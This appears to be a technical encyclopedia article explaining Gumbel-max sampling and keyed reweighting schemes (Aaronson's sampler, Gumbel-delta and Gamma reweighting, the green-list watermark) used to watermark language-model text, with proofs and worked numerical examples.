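# Gumbel-max sampling and keyed reweighting in language models

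## How a language model draws its next token

Gumbel-max sampling is a method for choosing randomly among options with known probabilities. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and takes the option with the largest sum. This is one common way for the software that runs a language model to choose each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The method can also watermark text, which means leaving a hidden statistical trace in it. If the software generates the random numbers from a secret key, anyone who holds the key can recompute them later and test whether a given text came from the model. Gumbel-max sampling with a key belongs to a wider family of methods called keyed reweighting, which use a key to change the model's probabilities for the next token before the software draws from them.

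Watermarks of this general type are already widely used. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Google has marked text from its Gemini products since 2024 with a related method, SynthID-Text, and Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that newly released Claude models would carry a watermark based on SynthID-Text.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model works with tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary holds something like ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called its logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It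 raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that a token i with logit zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. At T = 1 the formula is the plain softmax. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

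| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Most systems also exclude the least likely tokens, a step called truncation. Aboulalaâ estimates that in a vocabulary of fifty thousand, the many implausible tokens together hold perhaps 3% of the probability. At that rate, a 500-token reply would almost certainly contain at least one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the table, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three tokens at temperature 1 and only two at temperature 0.5. The order of temperature and truncation therefore matters, and *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation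 Sampling* (2026) makes this point about top-p in general. Systems usually apply temperature first.

The probabilities left after both steps are the next-token distribution. When a watermark's designers promise fidelity to the model, they normally mean fidelity to this distribution rather than to the raw softmax. Outsiders often cannot tell what this distribution is. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature of their APIs to 1.0, that several frontier models now reject any other sampling settings, and that the companies do not publish the settings of their consumer products.

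### The draw

The textbook method for picking a token lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and chooses a point on the line uniformly at random. At temperature 1 in the table, "look up order" covers 0 to 0.637 and "escalate case" covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a point at 0.70 selects "escalate case". The software appends the selected token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats.

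Some systems use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time, but this tends to produce flat text that gets stuck repeating itself. Sampling each token from the model's probabilities, given the tokens before it, avoids this and makes the whole text a sample from the model's distribution over texts.

The dart's position is seldom physically random. A computer normally gets it from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed and the same probabilities always give the same token, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, and watermarking relies on this.

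How much the dart matters depends on how spread out the distribution is. Entropy measures that spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. After Aboulalaâ's prompt "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability. If it has 0.99 and a single rival has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats. After another of Aboulalaâ's prompts, "The story begins with", many continuations are plausible. Ten equally likely tokens give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is the maximum for ten tokens. The toy agent's entropy is between these two values, at 0.96 nats for temperature 1 and 0.48 nats for temperature 0.5.

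Most tokens in real text are nearly certain, like "Paris" in the earlier example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured about a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning and found that 80% had an entropy below 0.672. The near-certain ones were often word endings, bits of source code and parts of mathematical expressions. *HTPO* (2026) found a similar pattern over 500 questions, and the high-entropy tokens were mostly at points where the reasoning could take a different direction. Any scheme that hides a signal in the draw has to put most of it in this high-entropy minority.

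### Replacing chance with a key

A provider can use a pseudorandom function to replace the fresh randomness with numbers that it can recompute. The function takes a secret key, which is a random string of bits known only to the provider, and some other input, and returns a number. The same key and input always return the same number, but the outputs look random to anyone without the key.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, computes the function from the key and the identifying numbers of the candidate token and the few tokens before it. The function multiplies each of these by a large prime, adds the products, scrambles the bits of the sum and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Each position before the candidate has its own prime, so the same tokens in a different order give a different value.

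Those few preceding tokens are called the context window, though the phrase more often means the much larger amount of input a model can take. The noise depends on them so that the detector can rebuild it at every position from the text and the key, without the prompt or the model. Running the model again with the same noise and comparing the results would not work because, as Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues point out in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, the detector does not have the user's prompt. The length of the window is a compromise. If a token is edited, the detector rebuilds the wrong noise at every position whose window includes that token, so shorter windows limit the damage. But shorter windows also recur more often, and each recurrence produces the same noise again.

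A two-token example shows how the noise leaves a trace. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5. The function gives each token a value between 0 and 1, and the software writes the one with the higher value. To someone without the key, the choice looks like a fair coin toss. Someone with the key can look up the value of each token the software wrote. These values average 2/3, because each is the larger of two uniform random numbers. The values of tokens that a person wrote without the key average 1/2. If one token has probability 1, the software writes it whatever its value, so the average is 1/2 for the model as well. The Gumbel-max trick extends this method to unequal probabilities.

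### Fidelity and recognition

The provider wants the text to follow the next-token distribution, so that the watermark does not make answers worse. It also wants a key holder to be able to recognise the text. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) frames the design problem as maximising detection while minimising distortion. The two aims do not conflict in the coin toss, but they do when entropy is low. If a token has probability 0.99, the key can barely affect the choice, and a strong signal at that position requires writing the other token more often than the model's probabilities warrant. Code is the standard example of low-entropy text.

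Detecting the watermark is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that someone wrote the text without the key. The detector computes a watermark score for each token (in the coin toss, its value), adds up the scores and reports a watermark if the total passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the probability that text written without the key passes the threshold, and the miss rate is the probability that watermarked text does not.

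In the coin-toss example, the average score over 100 tokens written without the key has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.029. A threshold of about 0.615, four standard deviations above the mean, gives a false positive rate of roughly 3 in 100,000. Watermarked text with a fair toss at every position averages 0.667 and falls below the threshold about 1.5% of the time. If only one position in five offers a choice, the expected average drops to 0.533, and 100 tokens will almost never be enough to detect the watermark. The expected score then takes about 1,200 tokens to reach four standard deviations above 0.5, which is 25 times the 48 tokens needed when every position offers a choice.

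Even at a low false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a detector that screens a million human-written texts will flag about thirty of them. The share of all flagged texts that those thirty make up also depends on how much watermarked text was screened, so it can't be calculated from the false positive rate alone.

The usual measure of fidelity is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it is 0.232 between the first two rows of the toy table. The distance also limits how well any test can identify which of two distributions a single draw came from. The test's false positive rate and miss rate add up to at least one minus the distance, so at distance zero no test does better than guessing.

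Kuditipudi and colleagues explain that a watermark can be detectable and still leave the distribution unchanged, because the detector looks at the text together with the key, and the two are correlated. Averaged over all keys, the coin in the example is fair, so its distance from a fair coin is zero. For one fixed key and context window, the outcome is certain and the distance is 0.5. A claim that a watermark does not distort the text therefore needs to specify what is being averaged over. A reweighting function is unbiased if its output, averaged over the random code that the key supplies, equals the original distribution, even if the output for a single code does not.

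The green-list watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) changes the next-token distribution even when averaged over keys. At each step the software hashes the previous token to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws as usual. Suppose δ = 2 and two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, each green half the time. When only the first is green, its probability rises to 0.985. When only the second is green, the first token's probability falls to 0.549, and when both or neither are green, nothing changes. Averaged over keys, the first token's probability is 0.834 instead of 0.9, a total variation distance of 0.066. To detect the watermark, the software counts green tokens and checks whether there are more than chance would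 explain. In one test, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token texts from a small open model, at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy.

### Proofs, experiments and deployed systems

Claims about keyed sampling rest on different kinds of evidence, which people often confuse when they argue about watermarks. A proof can show that a sampling rule is unbiased, or that no detector can do better than a certain rate on text of a given entropy. It holds for every model and prompt, but only under its assumptions, which often include truly random noise. A fast arithmetic recipe like the one in *TextSeal* only approximates such noise and is not cryptographically strong.

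Researchers use controlled experiments to measure how large an effect is on actual text, which proofs leave open. They generate replies with and without the watermark, keep the model and sampling settings the same, and compare test scores, human preferences or detection rates. They need a model they can run themselves, so the results cover only the models, languages and settings they tested.

Neither kind of evidence shows what a company has switched on. Nemecek and colleagues write that "evidence about a watermark family is not evidence about a deployment." Outsiders can check a deployed system for hidden characters and count the tokens it bills, but they cannot see how strongly the provider applies the watermark, the entropy below which it is switched off, how many keys there are, or where the detector's threshold lies. Google compared nearly twenty million live Gemini responses, which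 no outside laboratory could have done, but the comparison was not independent and Google published only the totals.

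## The Gumbel-max trick and its keyed version

In the previous section's coin toss, both tokens had probability 0.5, so the software could write the one with the higher keyed value. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, that rule would still pick each token half the time, because the keyed values are uniform. The Gumbel-max trick adjusts each token's value according to its probability, so that picking the highest adjusted value selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires.

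### The trick and its proof

The handicap relies on noise from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values such as the maximum of a large sample. A standard Gumbel variable G has the distribution function

P(G ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577 and a variance of π²/6. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) describes how to sample from it by drawing a uniform number U between 0 and 1 and computing G = −ln(−ln U). A U of 0.99 gives 4.60 and a U of 0.01 gives −1.53, so the noise has a long upper tail and a short lower one.

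The Gumbel-max trick draws an independent Gumbel number for each option, adds it to the logarithm of that option's probability, and returns the option with the largest sum (Maddison, 2016, *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo*).

The proof that this is an exact draw needs only the formula above. Give token i the score Sᵢ = ln pᵢ + Gᵢ. The score is at most x when Gᵢ is at most x − ln pᵢ, so

P(Sᵢ ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x + ln pᵢ)) = exp(−pᵢ e^(−x)).

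Differentiating with respect to x gives the density of the score:

pᵢ e^(−x) exp(−pᵢ e^(−x)).

Token i wins with a score of x if its own score is x and every other score is lower. The noise values are independent, so the density for this event is the density of Sᵢ at x multiplied by P(Sⱼ ≤ x) for every other token j. The exponents add up, and the product is

pᵢ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) Σⱼ pⱼ),

where the sum now runs over all tokens, including i. The probabilities sum to 1, which leaves

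pᵢ × e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)).

The factor after the multiplication sign is the density of a standard Gumbel variable. It integrates to 1 over all x, so token i has the highest score with probability pᵢ. Two scores tie with probability zero.

The last formula also shows that the winning score has the same distribution whichever token wins, so its value gives no information about which token won.

The proof barely changes if the software skips the softmax and adds the noise directly to the logits divided by T. The weights exp(zᵢ / T) then sum to some number Z instead of 1, and the same integral gives each token its weight divided by Z, which is its softmax probability. Huijben and colleagues show that multiplying the noise by T has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. To truncate the distribution, the software leaves the excluded tokens out when it takes the maximum. This selects the remaining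 tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, without a separate rescaling step.

### Equivalent forms

Much of the watermarking literature writes the rule without mentioning Gumbel noise at all. Substituting G = −ln(−ln U) into the score gives

ln pᵢ + Gᵢ = −ln(−ln Uᵢ / pᵢ).

Because −ln is a decreasing function, the token with the largest score has the smallest value of (−ln Uᵢ)/pᵢ. The same token therefore has the largest value of (ln Uᵢ)/pᵢ and, because the exponential function is increasing, the largest value of Uᵢ^(1/pᵢ). Given the same uniform numbers, all these rules select the same token.

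The version with the smallest value can be interpreted as a comparison of waiting times. The quantity −ln U follows the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for an event that occurs at a steady average rate. Dividing it by pᵢ gives the waiting time for an event with rate pᵢ. Huijben and colleagues illustrate this with a poster session at which, on average, eight students and two professors arrive per hour, independently of one another. The first visitor is a student with probability 8/10. Similarly, each token has an arrival rate equal to its probability, and the software writes the token that arrives first. The winning score is also independent of which token wins. In the example, visitors arrive at a combined rate of ten per hour, and knowing when the first one arrived doesn't change the probability that it was a student.

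As an example, suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and uniform numbers 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50. Later sections use these three tokens again.

| Token | p | U | Gumbel noise G | ln p + G | ln U / p | U^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.61 | −1.83 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 0.305 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −1.24 | −3.47 | 0.031 |

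B has the largest value in each of the last three columns, so the software writes B even though A is more probable. Since B's uniform number is 0.70, A would have needed one above 0.55 to win, and C one above 0.79. With new uniform numbers at every draw, A would win 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

### Origins in the study of choice

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) traces the trick to Emil Gumbel, citing his 1954 monograph *Statistical Theory of Extreme Values and Some Practical Applications*, which was based on four lectures at the US National Bureau of Standards. The link to choosing among options came from psychology. In 1927, Louis Thurstone modelled a person's choice by giving each option an inner value with normally distributed noise and assuming that the person chooses the option with the largest value.

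In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a different starting point, now called Luce's choice axiom. It holds that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. This property makes truncation easy. In the example, A is 5/3 times as likely as B whether or not C is available.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with showing that Thurstone's model satisfies Luce's axiom if the noise is double exponential, another name for Gumbel. Yellott added that other kinds of noise work equally well when people only ever compare two options, which is plausible because only the difference between the two noise values matters. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, and for that case Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the noise in Thurstone's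 model must be Gumbel for the winner to follow the softmax.

Computer scientists later adopted the trick as a sampling method. It was already well known for finite lists of options when *A\* Sampling* (Maddison, Tarlow and Minka, 2014) extended it to continuous quantities, which involve infinitely many noise values. The paper's algorithm generates only the noise values that could still affect the result and puts an upper bound on the rest. Two years later, Maddison showed that the trick has the same foundation as accept-reject sampling, an older method that proposes options at random and discards some of them. Both amount to finding the first arrival in a race between exponential waiting times.

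This work separated the random part of sampling from the probabilities, though it did not involve secret keys. The noise does not depend on the distribution, so someone can generate it without knowing the distribution, as watermark detection requires.

### Aaronson's keyed sampler

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out the keyed version in autumn 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. He described it that November in a lecture to the university's Effective Altruist club and posted the text on 28 November as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (Aaronson, 2022). He proposed that OpenAI's server select each token with a cryptographic pseudorandom function whose key only OpenAI knows. The lecture gives the rule only for equally probable tokens, where the software picks the one with the highest keyed value, as in the coin toss. Aaronson called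 the general case "a little more technical".

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Aaronson explained that one can derive the general selection rule by writing down the properties it should have and working backwards. The result is the power form of the Gumbel-max trick, which selects the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where rᵢ is the token's keyed value and pᵢ is its probability. A less probable token has a larger exponent, so its rᵢ must be closer to 1 for it to have a chance of being selected.

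Aaronson never wrote the scheme up as a paper. By the time there was a draft to start on, as Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, recalls, the field had already absorbed the idea and moved past it. Researchers therefore cite the 2022 lecture, and the clearest statement of the algorithm comes from others, such as Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*. To write a token, the software does the following:

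1. It takes the last few tokens of the text as the context window. Lattimore's example uses three. Aaronson's prototype at OpenAI worked with runs of five tokens, meaning four preceding tokens and the candidate.
2. For every candidate token i, it computes a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 from the key, the context window and the candidate.
3. It gets the next-token distribution from the model in the usual way.
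4. It writes the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), moves the context window forward by one token and starts again.

To test a text later, the detector computes each token's r by feeding the key, the preceding tokens and the token itself into the same function. It then checks whether these values are higher overall than chance would explain. If the three tokens of the example had keyed values of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50, the software would write B, and the detector would later recover the 0.70. This calculation does not reveal that B had probability 0.3 or that A was the most likely token.

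The detector works without the prompt because it uses only rᵢ, which the prompt does not affect as long as the context window lies within the copied passage. The prompt does affect pᵢ, which the software uses together with rᵢ to choose a token. One reader of Aaronson's blog objected in 2026 that a passage copied from the middle of a chatbot's reply, without the question, gives quite different probabilities for each next word, so the detector could not reconstruct what the model had done. Aaronson replied that this was, in a sense, the main technical problem the scheme solved.

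In the AXRP interview, Aaronson gave a rule of thumb for the length of the context window. If someone is likely to change one word in every K, the window should be shorter than K, so that some windows survive the editing. Within that limit, it should be as long as possible, which makes the watermark harder to notice.

The scheme changes only the last step, in which the server picks a token from the neural network's output probabilities. In an interview, Aaronson described it as a wrapper around the model and said he did not know how to build it into the model's weights. Anyone who runs a copy of the model on their own computer can therefore sample without the scheme.

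Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* calls the watermarking method the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme", but machine-learning researchers already used "Gumbel-Softmax" for a smoothed version of the trick. That version replaces the single winner with a blend of options so that researchers can train networks containing random choices. The watermark always selects one option, so in the next section's terms it is a reweighting function that moves all the probability onto that option.

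### What the proof guarantees

The proof assumes truly random noise, but the keyed version uses pseudorandom numbers. If the pseudorandom function is good, someone without the key cannot distinguish a single token, chosen with noise the software has not used before, from an ordinary draw from the next-token distribution. Aaronson told AXRP that telling them apart would require breaking the pseudorandom function.

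The guarantee holds only when the key is unknown. For someone who has the key and can compute the model's probabilities, B's probability in the example is 1 rather than 0.3. The guarantee also covers only one token at a time, and extending it to a whole text requires fresh, independent noise at every position. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so if every token is drawn with exactly the model's probabilities whatever came earlier, the whole text is too.

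Aaronson's sampler derives its noise from the text, so it reuses the same numbers when the same few tokens recur. Lattimore notes that the usual statistical assumptions are, strictly speaking, false, both because of this reuse and because the numbers are only pseudorandom. Lattimore suggests that cryptographic arguments and a modified way of generating the noise could repair them.

This explains why two claims about the scheme seem to contradict each other. In April 2023 Aaronson said on AXRP that it had "zero degradation of the model output quality". Three months later Kuditipudi and colleagues wrote that Aaronson's watermark systematically biases the model's output, and that the bias is obvious for some prompts. They use a stricter standard, under which the distribution of the whole text must stay the same up to some chosen number of tokens. Aaronson's argument is about how a single choice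 looks to a user without the key. With a fixed key, B follows the same context window every time the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A user who sees the window only once cannot notice this, but a user who sees it a hundred times can, without breaking any cryptography.

With the plain keyed sampler, a fixed key and prompt give the same reply every time, provided the computed probabilities are the same. The key and the first context window determine the noise for the first token, and that noise and the model's probabilities determine the token. The token then becomes part of the next context window, and the process repeats to the end of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that a model's text is deterministic once all the noise is fixed. A user who repeats a question would therefore get the same answer word for word, whereas ordinary sampling would normally give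 a different one.

Greedy decoding is also deterministic, but it would select A in the example because A is the most probable token. The keyed sampler selects B because its reply is a random sample fixed by the key, and a different key would give a different sample.

Aaronson knew of the problem and suggested on AXRP that a provider could mix keyed choices with ordinary random ones. Suppose the software flips a truly random coin at each position to choose between the two methods. Each token still has the right probability, since both methods are exact, and repeated questions get different answers again. But the watermark is weaker, because tokens chosen at random have keyed values no higher than chance, which halves the average excess that the detector measures. By the arithmetic in the earlier coin-toss example, the detector then needs about four times as much text to reach the same confidence.

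### Inverse transform sampling

The textbook method from the previous section, inverse transform sampling, is also exact. It adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order and picks the first token at which the running total reaches the uniform random number u.

*Scalable Discrete Sampling as a Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2015) compares inverse transform sampling with the Gumbel-max trick. Inverse transform sampling uses one random number per draw but must first add up all the weights. The Gumbel-max trick doesn't need the total but uses one random number per option. For a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the figure Aaronson gives for GPT, the trick could require 100,000 keyed values for every token generated, although truncation reduces this to one per remaining candidate.

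Inverse transform sampling also depends on the order of the vocabulary, a difference that matters more for watermarking. Suppose u = 0.60 for the same three tokens. In the order A, B, C, token A covers the line from 0 to 0.5 and B from 0.5 to 0.8, so the draw gives B. In the order C, A, B, token A covers 0.2 to 0.7, so the draw gives A. In the order A, C, B, it gives C. The same number can therefore select any of the three tokens, depending on an order unrelated to the model. Under the Gumbel-max trick, each token has its own noise value, so reordering the vocabulary doesn't change the result.

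The order also matters when the model's probabilities change. Suppose that A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and that B and C shrink in proportion, to 0.24 and 0.16. With the order A, B, C and u = 0.82, inverse transform sampling gives C before the change and B after it, because A's longer interval moves B's interval up to cover 0.82. This happens even though B has become less likely and the ratio of B's probability to C's is unchanged. It cannot happen with the Gumbel-max trick if the noise stays the same. Whether B or C scores higher depends only on their noise and the ratio of their probabilities, so a rise in A's probability either leaves the selected token unchanged or changes it to A.

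A provider can still build a watermark from a keyed u, although detection is less direct. The detector can recompute u, but it cannot determine which stretch of the line the chosen token covered, because that depends on the probabilities of every token earlier in the order. It can instead check whether low values of u tend to select tokens early in the order and high values late ones. This check requires the order, which the provider can generate by shuffling the vocabulary with the key. Gamma reweighting starts with such a shuffle.

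## Gumbel-delta and Gamma reweighting

Aaronson's keyed sampler moves all the probability onto one token. A key can also change the probabilities less drastically, so that the software still draws the token at random from the new distribution. *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes both approaches in one framework and states the condition under which they leave the model's distribution unchanged on average.

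### Codes and reweighting functions

In this framework, the key and the context window produce a random code E. Depending on the method, the code is a single number, a list of numbers or an ordering of the vocabulary. The code space is the set of all possible codes, and a probability distribution over it gives the chance of each code when the key is unknown. A reweighting function R takes a code E and a next-token distribution P and returns a new distribution, R_E(P). The software draws the next token from this keyed distribution instead of from P.

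The reweighting function is unbiased if, for every distribution P and every token i,

average over E of R_E(P)(i) = pᵢ.

The condition has to hold for every distribution P because the model produces a new distribution at every position, and the code does not depend on it. A rule can satisfy the condition for one distribution and fail it for another. The green-list boost leaves two equally likely tokens equally likely on average, since each gains as often as it loses. But with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and δ = 2, it lowered the first token's average probability to 0.834.

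A function that ignores the code and returns P is also unbiased, but it leaves no trace in the text. A watermark needs keyed distributions that differ from P for individual codes but average to P across codes.

An unbiased watermark does not change the expected value of any score assigned to the outputs, whether for quality, length or anything else, because that value depends only on how often each output occurs. Hu and colleagues call this downstream invariance. For a single token it follows directly from the condition above, but for a whole text it also requires independent codes at different positions, which repeated context windows can prevent. Hu and colleagues compared summaries and translations with and without their watermarks and found no loss of quality.

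### Putting all the probability on one token

Hu and colleagues' simplest method is delta-reweighting, named after the delta distribution, which gives one outcome a probability of 1. The code is a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The software uses u to select a token by inverse transform sampling and gives that token a probability of 1. The method is unbiased because inverse transform sampling selects each token with its original probability.

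Gumbel-delta reweighting also puts all the probability on one token but uses a different code. The code is a list of independent standard Gumbel numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the keyed distribution is

R_E(P)(i) = 1 if token i has the largest value of ln pᵢ + Gᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Gumbel-delta reweighting gives token i probability 1 if it wins the Gumbel-max trick and 0 otherwise, so the average of this value is the probability that token i wins. That probability is pᵢ by the integral in the previous section, so Gumbel-delta reweighting is unbiased.

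Hu and colleagues introduced the Gumbel version in an appendix as another way to implement delta-reweighting. Its advantage is that the detector does not need the model's probabilities. The name DeltaGumbel appears in a later paper by two of them, Hu and Huang (2024), *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*. That paper is mainly about the conflict between watermarking and speculative sampling, which speeds up generation.

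As *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, both versions have the same set of possible keyed distributions, one for each token in the vocabulary, with all the probability on that token. The versions differ in which token each code selects. In the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the inverse-transform code u = 0.60 (with the order A, B, C) and the Gumbel code 0.09, 1.03, 0.37 both give the keyed distribution 0, 1, 0.

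### Gamma reweighting

Gamma reweighting, the other method that Hu and colleagues proposed, usually leaves some of the choice to chance. Its code is an ordering of the whole vocabulary, with every ordering equally likely. The software does the following:

1. It uses the key and the context window to shuffle the tokens.
2. It computes F(i), the total probability of the first i tokens in the shuffled order, with F(0) = 0.
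3. It converts each total into S(i) = max(2F(i) − 1, 0).
4. It gives the token in place i the new probability S(i) − S(i − 1).

For the order A, B, C, the totals F are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Step 3 turns them into 0, 0.6 and 1, and the differences give A a probability of 0, B 0.6 and C 0.4. This erases the left half of the line from 0 to 1 and stretches the right half to twice its length. A token that lies across the midpoint loses only the part to the left of it. In the order B, A, C, token A covers 0.3 to 0.8, so it loses 0.2 and keeps 0.3, which doubles to 0.6.

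With three tokens there are six possible orders:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averages in the last row equal the original probabilities. In four of the six orders, two tokens remain possible, and the software picks one of them with ordinary randomness. Someone who has the key and the model's probabilities can then rule out one token but cannot predict which of the other two the software will pick.

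The Greek letters in the original names, δ-reweight and γ-reweight, are only labels. They are unrelated to the Gamma distribution in statistics and to the green-list scheme, where δ is the size of the boost and γ is a share of the vocabulary.

### Why Gamma reweighting is unbiased

Hu and colleagues explain informally that every token is equally likely to fall in the discarded region or the doubled one. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a full proof for a broader family of functions that includes Gamma. The proof pairs each order with its reverse.

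In any order of the vocabulary, a token with probability p covers a stretch of the line with length p. A length l of this stretch lies to the left of the line's midpoint and the remaining length r lies to the right, so l + r = p. Gamma reweighting discards the left part and doubles the right, which gives the token a probability of 2r.

Reversing the order produces a mirror image of the line. The part of the token that was to the left of the midpoint is now to the right, so the token gets a probability of 2l. The average over the two orders is

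(2r + 2l) / 2 = l + r = p.

Every order has one reverse, and the two are equally likely, so the average over all orders is also p for any distribution and vocabulary size. In the table, A gets 0.6 in the order B, A, C and 0.4 in the reverse order C, A, B, which average to 0.5.

The proof also shows why the cut has to be at one half. Suppose the software discarded only the first fifth of the line and multiplied the rest by 1.25, and that two tokens had probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. When the more likely token comes first, it keeps 0.7 of the line, which becomes 0.875. When it comes last, the other token is discarded and the more likely token's probability becomes 1. Its average probability is 0.9375 instead of 0.9. Across an order and its reverse, a cut at one fifth keeps the middle of the line twice but each end only once, which favours tokens that cover the middle. Wu and colleagues correct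 this by mixing two cuts, one at a chosen point and one at its mirror image.

### Why the green-list boost is biased

The green-list boost also uses a random code to raise some tokens' probabilities and lower others', but its gains and losses do not cancel. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is green, each with probability 1/3, and the boost is δ = 2. The software multiplies the green token's probability by e², or about 7.39, and divides all three probabilities by their new total.

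| Green token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.171 | 0.760 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.649 |
| Average | 0.424 | 0.321 | 0.255 |

On average A falls from 0.5 to 0.424, and C rises from 0.2 to 0.255. The bias comes from dividing by the new total. When A is green, that total is 4.19, because the boost applies to half of the original probability. When C is green, it is 2.28, so the division reduces A's boost more than C's. Gamma reweighting avoids this bias because it always discards exactly half of the probability, however many tokens that involves, and so multiplies what remains by 2.

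A larger boost increases the bias. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a hard version, which bans red tokens. If only one of the three tokens is green, the hard version always selects it, so A, B and C each appear a third of the time whatever the model's probabilities are.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem in low-entropy text with two tokens, one green and one red, whose probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. They show that any positive boost lowers the average probability of the likely token. At δ = 2 it falls only from 0.99 to 0.965, but the unlikely token becomes three and a half times as common.

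### Measuring the departure from the original distribution

Gumbel-delta and Gamma reweighting both have an average equal to P, so the average cannot show which one leaves the stronger trace. The difference lies in how far the keyed distribution for a single code departs from P. A common measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution Q from P,

D(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where tokens with qᵢ = 0 contribute nothing. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, as for entropy. The order of the two distributions matters. D(P‖Q) would be infinite whenever the key rules out a token that the model could have written.

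*Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a watermark's strength as the average of D(R_E(P)‖P) over all codes. Under Gumbel-delta reweighting, the divergence is −ln pᵢ when token i wins. In the example, this is 0.69 nats for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C. Token i wins with probability pᵢ, so the average is the entropy of P, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 1.03 nats in the example.

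For Gamma reweighting, the average comes from the table of six orders. Every token that lies wholly to the right of the midpoint has exactly doubled in probability, so it contributes ln 2 times its new probability. In four orders no token lies across the midpoint, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the order B, A, C it is

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.387 nats,

and in the order C, A, B a similar calculation gives 0.327. The average of all six is 0.58 nats.

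Gamma's average cannot exceed ln 2, or one bit per token, however many tokens are plausible. Gamma at most doubles any token's probability, so every ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is at most 2 and every logarithm in the sum is at most ln 2.

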